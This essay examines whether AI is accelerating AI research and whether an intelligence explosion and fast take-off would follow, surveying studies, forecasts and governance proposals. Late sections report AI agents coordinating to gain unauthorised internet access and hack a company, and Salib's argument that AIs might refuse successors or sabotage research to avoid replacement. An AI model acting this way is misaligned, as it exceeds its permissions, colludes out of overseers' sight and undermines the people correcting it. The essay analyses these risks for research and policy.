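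Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids counting lines of code, but people can misjudge the effect. In a 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19% (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract).

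That trial tested the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. Repeating it has become difficult because programmers now expect so much from AI. METR (2026) found that its follow-up study lacked the tasks on which AI would probably help most, and perhaps also the most enthusiastic AI users. The follow-up's result is likely to be a lower bound on how much AI helps.

People can also work faster without producing proportionately more value. Someone who uses AI to make a dozen charts in the time one used to take gains little if only one of them was worth making. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Respondents reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic.

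Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI has literally made Anthropic's technical staff four times as productive. A literal fourfold gain would be as useful to Anthropic as having these staff do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity gain at about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

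Tests of particular research skills provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In one test, Anthropic has each new model speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Its 2025 models chose better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

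A large gain on one program may not predict later gains, because the easiest improvements run out. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. When people do the work, each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This suggests that agents may be much better at finding easy improvements than at sustaining a line of research, at least on a program that skilled people have already improved many times.

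### How fast the laboratories are moving

A laboratory's overall speed of progress matters more than these partial measures. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research. METR later judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

METR's study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is the most thorough so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty,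 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. If so, progress in algorithms and data must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. For example, if algorithms had been getting three times as efficient each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, roughly the industry's trend, the combined effect would have equaled a 13.5-fold increase in computing power each year. Making 1.9 years of that progress in one year requires a combined gain of about 140-fold. If training compute still grew only 4.5-fold, algorithms had to become about 31 times as efficient, slightly more than three years' progress at the old rate.

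Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to verify. He said revealing what drove the speed-up would risk giving other developers a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

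METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, the kind on which AI has improved fastest, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look greater than it was. But the index has also sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

A new method can also nearly double the speed of progress without much help from AI systems. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, when laboratories were turning to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the doubling it found probably came on top of this earlier acceleration.

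An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, raised a better objection. Besides the computing power used for training, Anthropic's AI assistants need more whenever they write code or design experiments, and every leading laboratory has greatly increased this kind of use. The acceleration may therefore depend partly on rising spending. AI's contribution would still be real, but the acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues when spending on computers stops rising, and Anthropic has not tested whether it would.

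In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet on 28 October Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent company, said that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases (therandomarchivist, *2027*). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International).

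These statements can be reconciled if improvements are getting harder to find, because a laboratory may then need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. AI would be a major factor in its gains even though the gains came no faster. DeepMind's progress may also have sped up after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more optimistic than the data justified.

### Why ideas have to wait for computers

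A researcher who thinks of a better way to train AI usually has to test it by training one model with the change and another without it, sometimes repeating both to check that the difference was not luck. A change that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so promising ideas need bigger and more expensive tests. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went to the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce them.

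If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 10,000 while the number of computers stayed the same, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. How much this would slow research depends on how far extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Better thinking can help by rejecting bad ideas early, predicting results, or getting more information from a small test.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A high σ means that one input can easily replace another, as a taxi can replace a bus. A low σ means that each is of little use without the other, like a left shoe and a right shoe. A common formula for research effort R, with labour L and experimental computing power E given equal weight, is

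R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(L × E). The table shows what 10,000 times as much labour would achieve without any more computing power.

| σ | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold |
| 2 | about 2,550-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could only double research effort, which would rule out a long intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of computers. If the elasticity is 2, having limited computing power for experiments would hardly matter.

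In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their spending between computing power and researchers. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can easily replace the other. If they keep the mix about the same, they probably need both.

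The result was inconclusive because it depended on what counts as an experiment. If every unit of computing power is equally useful, the companies could do far more experimentation per researcher, and labour and computing power look like good substitutes. But the largest models grew enormously over the same period, and if useful experiments have to grow with them, the extra computing power allowed far fewer additional experiments. On that assumption, labour and computing power look like complements, which are of little use without each other. The data could not show which assumption was right. Even a clear answer would have described companies with at most thousands of researchers, and it might not apply to millions of AI researchers.

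Evidence from algorithms gives some support to the pessimistic assumption. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If the best new ideas pay off mainly at large scale, a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers could soon run out of usable ideas. But companies may have found such ideas because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers confined to small experiments might look for algorithms that work well at small scale.

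AI may also make better use of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

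This is the strongest evidence so far that better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of computers. If the result carries over to a laboratory's largest experiments, Opus 5.5 could get as much from 1,000 chips as those experts would from 2,300. It may not carry over, because some experiments need a very large model however well the researcher chooses them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could measure the bottleneck by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The best evidence so far from inside a laboratory is METR's study of Anthropic, which found no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent further progress within the next 12 months.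 METR was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

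## Whether superintelligence would follow AGI quickly

A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast as it used to could still be months or decades away from superintelligence. Writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "take-off". The phrase "fast take-off" conflates how long this transition takes with whether progress is continuous or comes in jumps, where a single advance brings as much improvement as many earlier years of work.

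Whether AI ability jumps suddenly is a separate question from how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. If each generation of AI were 20% better than the last and took a day to build, ability would rise a hundredfold in 26 days without any jump. Or someone might discover an algorithm that took machines from far below the human level to AGI overnight, and researchers might then need fifty years to reach superintelligence. A government that wants warning before AGI arrives should worry about jumps, while one that plans to write its laws afterwards should worry about how soon superintelligence would follow.

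### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified take-offs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He modelled the speed with a simple formula:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and then because the AI would do more of the work itself. He expected recalcitrance to fall, partly because a human-level machine could quickly read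 the whole internet and its owners could buy it more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

The guide objects that developers would probably have used up these easy gains before AGI. A machine that can read that fast would have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. The training of today's models supports this objection, since developers used vast amounts of online text while the models were still far from AGI. The guide also doubts that attention speeds up research very much. Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, yet several measures of progress in those technologies hardly responded. This is only one example, but it is evidence against assuming that a rush of investment would be enough.

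In Bostrom's model, the crossover is the point beyond which the system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by people's work on it. Suppose that a laboratory's staff contribute 10 units of research a year, its first AGI contributes 1, and the AI's contribution rises in proportion to its ability. By the time the AI contributes 10 units, its ability has risen tenfold, but total research has risen only from 11 units to 20. The next tenfold rise in ability takes total research from 20 units to 110. Past the crossover, ability grows roughly exponentially if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, stays constant. Faster growth requires recalcitrance to fall.

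The crossover could come long after AGI, as in this example and in Bostrom's own diagram, because one more researcher of ordinary ability makes little difference to a large laboratory. It could also come before AGI, if a machine could do most of the research but was poor at many other things. The timing depends on what counts as research. Anthropic has already passed the crossover by lines of code, since Claude writes most of them, but people still decide what to research, so by that standard the company has not reached it.

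### One project or many firms

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated take-off online in 2008, they disagreed most about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools, improves itself in private, and then suddenly dominates most industries. Investors would be right to doubt such a firm, and Hanson asked why an AI project deserved less doubt. His closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computer tools to develop better computer tools. Engelbart's ideas spread through the industry, but his own group never dominated it.

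Hanson expected AI to develop in a similar way. Most improvements would be small, and firms would buy, copy and trade them, so growth could speed up enormously while remaining spread across the economy. Yudkowsky replied that better tools had not changed Engelbart's brain, whereas an AI could improve the mind it uses to design improvements. If a few deep insights could start that process, the first project to have them might outgrow the rest of the world before anyone else caught up.

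The evidence since then is mixed. Hanson expected the first AIs of this kind to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has progressed far faster than brain uploading, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. He seems to have been right about how improvements arrive, since Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, and less through breakthroughs. No company has left the others far behind, either. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leaders.

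But a constant lag matters more when progress is fast. If superintelligence comes twenty years after AGI, a rival seven months behind the leader is a close competitor. If it comes after one year, the leader will have a superintelligence when its rival is only five months past AGI. The close race of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because the same small lead could become decisive if progress sped up.

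### Christiano's test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Arguments about fast takeoff*, although he still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance. He proposed measuring take-off by its effect on the economy, and called it slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

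"Slow" is a misleading word for this. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, which would be extraordinary. A slow take-off in this sense could still include an intelligence explosion. If output doubled in eight years, then in four, two, one, and so on, it would pass Christiano's test and still go to infinity after 16 years.

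Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the period *before* powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, because before anyone can build an extremely valuable machine, somebody can usually build and sell a slightly worse one. People who expect a fast takeoff think something makes weak AI far less useful. If Christiano is right, the world starts changing earlier, which is what he meant by the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He and Yudkowsky discussed this claim in 2021.

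His test has a flaw that matters more now than it did in 2018. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI can grow smoothly for years while it is too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI supplies 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After three years, total output is only 16% higher. After six, it is more than five times as high. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, before any four-year doubling has finished, so the test counts this as a fast take-off even though AI's growth rate never changed. Quadrupling is a plausible rate, since the revenue of the leading AI companies was growing about 4.1-fold a year in late 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

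Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is a poor measure of take-off. Output can lag behind ability, because laws, habits and the time it takes to build factories could keep a very capable AI out of most of the economy. This lag also affects Christiano's test. If a one-year doubling of output began in early 2028, the take-off would count as slow only if output had grown by more than 80% in 2027. Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI progress would soon become very rapid. If he is right, the take-off could be fast by his own definition even without a sudden jump in AI ability.

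### Where the clock starts

Measuring how quickly superintelligence follows AGI requires knowing when AGI arrived, which is hard to determine because a machine's abilities are uneven. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review by the research group AI Impacts, explains that a machine can replace a person at a task only if it has at least a minimal level of every ability the task involves. By the time its weakest ability is good enough, some of the others will be far above the human level. For example, a car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere may be much better than people at noticing bicycles.

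Suppose that AI can do all AI research by 2028 but learns too poorly from experience to count as AGI until 2030, and that it becomes superintelligent in 2031. Superintelligence would then arrive one year after AGI but three years after automated research. Measuring only from AGI would make the take-off look very fast, even though most of the acceleration would have happened before AGI.

AI may already be accelerating AI development before AGI exists. METR concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress in October, the same month Hassabis said AGI was years away. If he is right, a short interval between AGI and superintelligence would be poor evidence that AGI had set off the intelligence explosion, because the acceleration began earlier.

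### Arguments for a jump at AGI

AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, the best chess programs gained a bit over five years' worth of progress at once. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology. The group had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It then reviewed eleven reasons to think AGI might be an exception and found none convincing, though it considered the question open.

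One of these reasons is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could become millions of AGIs almost at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can also spread to millions of machines overnight, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge an existing jump in capability, but it doesn't create one. This reply fits the present situation, since data centres are already full of copies of current models.

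Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm that nobody has found yet. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. AI Impacts would take the idea more seriously if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and that such inventions do tend to cause jumps. It is similarly doubtful about the argument from human evolution, because natural selection was not optimizing for the things people are unusually good at.

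A subtler argument is that smooth progress can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold, as when slightly better boats make it possible to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, gunmakers would spend heavily to reach that speed. The first gun to do so would have much faster bullets than earlier guns but would also cost much more, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump.

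The reply depends on people seeing the threshold coming and knowing how to spend money on reaching it, which isn't always the case in AI. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 leapt after a cheap software change preserved its reasoning between steps. If a single weakness of that kind were holding back an AI that was otherwise excellent at research, fixing it could make automated research arrive quite suddenly.

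AI Impacts treats the intelligence explosion separately from jumps in progress, because feedback would make each step only a little faster than the last. If the steps sped up enough, the result would look like a jump, but so far it doesn't. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic gains less than one extra year of progress per year, far short of the ten that AI Impacts considers large.

### The forecasts and what has happened since

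In 2023 Davidson built a model of how AI would automate its own development. He estimated the time from when AI can do 20% of the relevant tasks, well before AGI, to when it can do all of them. With his inputs, the model gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. It is less useful for the years after AGI, because Davidson has not claimed that it describes them well.

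*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a more dramatic prediction as a story. AI automates coding at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. At the time, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but they thought a later date was more likely than not.

One of them, Eli Lifland, explained in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that they had estimated the length of the take-off by splitting it into milestones and guessing how long human researchers alone would need to get from one to the next. They then divided each time by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need three years and AI made research five times as fast, the step would take about seven months. Lifland admitted that the time people would need was hard to estimate, and the result depends heavily on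 it.

By December 2025 the group had a new model in which "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, is central. The outcome depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at the old ratio and six and a half years at the new one. More computing power and better coding would shorten the longer time. In 38% of the new model's simulations, the doublings still got shorter.

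The group has since revised its dates several times. An "automated coder" can replace a company's whole coding staff. The later "superhuman AI researcher" milestone comes when a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for research than on the best human team working without AI.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Davidson | AGI | 2040 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | About a year after AI automates coding in early 2027 |
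| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median of mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The April forecast revised one from three months earlier, when Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario had been roughly right about how far behind Chinese AI would be, but wrong that China's government would have merged its companies' AI projects by then.

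Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the group's scenario. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

This conclusion relies heavily on one uncertain number. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of between 1.24 and 2.6. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software progress 1.5-fold by early 2026, so at the low end of METR's range events would be well behind the scenario. Lifland's forecast has also changed a lot. In eleven months he went from expecting automated coding in 2032 to expecting a harder milestone in 2027. He may well have been right to change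 his mind, but a forecast that has moved this far could move back.

Others who take the risk seriously are less confident. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Most people in AI safety still expect the most extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

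If AGI arrives earlier, superintelligence will not necessarily follow it more quickly. In the December 2025 model, an earlier AGI does go with a faster take-off, because some of the same assumptions speed up both. Kokotajlo was unsure that this holds in reality. If AGI came late, companies would have so many computers by then that take-off might be extremely fast. The best evidence about Anthropic's present pace cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

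The group's estimates of how long the transition would take are much more spread out than its headlines suggest. In the podcast, Lifland gave a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of more than ten years. The group has since accounted for the time needed to train each new AI model, which makes very short take-offs less likely. However, its forecasting model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and all three forecasters adjusted its take-off, at least in part, to be faster. Even if the feedback proved weak, progress would probably continue. If the trends that Genewein and colleagues extrapolate held, a company could run about a thousand times as many copies of its first AGI after three years.

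The forecasters' definitions also narrow the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Their AGI has to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and their superintelligence only has to be twice as far above the best people as those people are above a typical professional. The gap would be wider if AGI only had to match a typical person, or if superintelligence had to outperform tens of thousands of experts, as Genewein and colleagues describe.

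Even *AI 2027*, which many readers found very fast, describes a moderate take-off on Bostrom's scale. The quickest take-offs in the December 2025 model lasted months. A take-off of minutes or days would probably require an AI that could become superintelligent without training a new model, perhaps by rewriting the software around itself. Ord expects that kind of improvement to run out soonest.

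## Whether people or machines would choose to continue

Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The whole argument from AGI to a singularity likewise depends on nobody choosing to slow down or stop. An AI that can build a better AI starts an explosion only if it builds one and its successors do the same. Either the people in charge or the machines themselves might stop the process.

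### Circumstances and motives

Chalmers assumes that anyone who is able to do something and wants to do it enough will do it if circumstances are reasonably favourable. So if systems never use their ability to create more intelligent ones, the reason must be either circumstances or motives. Chalmers calls unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money, situational defeaters. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where those who could build the next system don't want to, and active prevention, where someone stops them by legal, financial or military means. Either kind could occur before AGI or at any point afterwards.

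Some disasters would also be deliberate choices. If a government bombed another country's data centres to keep it from reaching superintelligence, the laboratory using them would suffer a disaster caused by that government's decision to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he gives no figures and little direct argument. One reason to agree is that people or machines could decide to stop at any generation. If there were a 5% chance of a permanent halt at each of 20 generations, the process would have about a 36% chance of getting through them all. But Chalmers thinks it is far from obvious that any defeater will occur.

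### Why an AI might refuse to build a successor

Many writers assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. The usual reason, given in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, is that becoming smarter will probably help you achieve whatever you want. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most such AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system behaves, so his argument does not require machines to have feelings.

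Salib starts from the standard argument for why humans should worry about superintelligence. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goal they intend. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, possibly at its creator's expense. An AI thinking of building a more capable AI would face the same danger.

He illustrates this with an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. In his example, the AI builds a better paper-clip maker and trains it with a copy of its own reward system. If each machine earns rewards only for the clips it makes itself, the first must now compete with a better machine for the world's steel.

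The two machines could instead share a single reward for all the clips they make. This still may not work, because training can produce a goal that differs from the one the reward was meant to teach. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. Its successor may discover that casting clips is faster, and learn to value casting. The successor would then make more clips, but by the first AI's values it would be wasting metal. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

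Experiments have produced this kind of mismatch. In one that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

An AI would refuse to improve AI only if it could recognise this danger before it could remove it. Salib expects AIs to learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve AI, and only later to make a successor share their goals. Most people can follow the argument about the danger, few can do AI research, and nobody has solved the last problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly the human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

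His ordering is plausible, but so far AI systems have not held back from helping to build their successors. Salib found that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, and the problem of giving AI the right goals remains unsolved, yet AI systems now do much of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

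Salib could answer that today's models have no stable goals of their own to protect, or that people are making the decisions. Either answer would limit his argument to machines that have such goals and enough independence to act on them. A machine docile enough to meet Good's condition would presumably build a successor when people told it to.

### How improvement could continue anyway

An AI might avoid the danger by changing itself gradually instead of building a separate successor. Salib replies that retraining can also alter a system's goals, and that it makes no difference whether the result counts as the same machine. Small steps reduce the risk at each stage, but the risks add up because a version with new goals would have no reason to restore the old ones. If each change had a 1% chance of altering the AI's goals, the original goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 changes.

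But some improvements need not affect an AI's goals. If an AI found a way to run the same model on half as many chips, it could run twice as many copies without retraining. Ord's "labour explosion" requires only improvements of this kind. Salib objects that copies might compete if each valued only its own achievements, and that large groups often act in ways their members did not intend.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that copies of an AI need not compete with each other. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Salib's argument is therefore much stronger against building smarter successors than against running more copies of the same AI.

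An AI might also work out how to give a successor its own goals, in which case its refusal would only delay the explosion. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test on a related problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% of it using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the problem remains open, but AI may help solve it sooner than Salib expected.

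An AI might design a successor before it knew how to guarantee that the successor would share its goals. Companies regularly replace their models, so if the AI refused, somebody else would probably design its successor. Designing one that was only likely to share its goals could still be the better option. Salib concludes instead that the threat of replacement might lead AIs to sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

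Finally, an explosion may need only one willing system. If 20 AIs each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all refused would be only 12%. Salib thinks they could coordinate better than people do, because they might be able to show one another their code, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be very few of them at first. However, developers can discard or retrain a model that refuses and keep one that cooperates. Unless the AIs could prevent this, their reluctance would not stop an explosion that people wanted.

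Chalmers suggests designing the first human-level systems to be strongly averse to creating further systems, so that people have time to study each generation before deciding whether to build the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits it is far from foolproof. It would also require every leading developer to accept the delay.

### Competition and the chance of an agreement

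Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down.

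Salib suggests that the situation may instead be a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to slow down as long as the other does too. The table shows illustrative values for one laboratory's outcomes, where higher is better.

| Outcome for one laboratory | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival slows | 4 | 2 |
| Both slow | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

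The two games differ only in the value of winning the race. If winning is worth 4, a laboratory will be tempted to break any agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. If winning is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would probably lose control of what it built, a laboratory mainly needs proof that its rivals have slowed down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If most leaders agreed with him, cooperation would be easier. But even in a stag hunt, a laboratory that expects its rivals to race should race too.

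The financial pressure to continue is enormous. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone.

Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to MINT's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). A company can evidently pause briefly after a frightening incident, but giving up a lead for years would be much harder.

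An agreement or a law might achieve a longer pause. Chalmers accepts that active prevention is entirely possible but doubts it could work indefinitely. One difficulty is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. If that continued, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years. Regulators would have more and more possible developers to watch, unless the agreement or law also slowed progress in chips and algorithms.

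The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed leaving enforcement to an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would block attempts to build anything similar until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have a more capable AI that it could not control. Enormous international coordination might prevent this, but then people would already have managed much of the cooperation that the nanny was supposed to provide.

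### The September 2026 proposals

The most prominent recent attempt to prepare for this choice is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They worry most that AI could compress years of progress into months or less.

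Chan and colleagues cite estimates of Forethought's *r* for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it.

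Chan and colleagues' first priority is visibility. AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, so outsiders might not notice that an intelligence explosion had begun. The paper's proposal is that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they supervise their AI systems. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

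The second is **steering and constraint**. Governments could require adequate safety measures before a company continues, or limit how fast AI capabilities may increase. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and to verify that other countries keep an agreement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

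The third is **adaptation**, in case an explosion happens anyway. This includes emergency plans, defences against biological attacks, and safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power.

Chan and colleagues propose measures that would make it more practical for people to choose a halt later, but they do not call for an immediate one. Better information would help governments decide when to act, and verification would give competitors a reason to slow down together. Many of these measures could take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to start before they know whether an explosion is coming.

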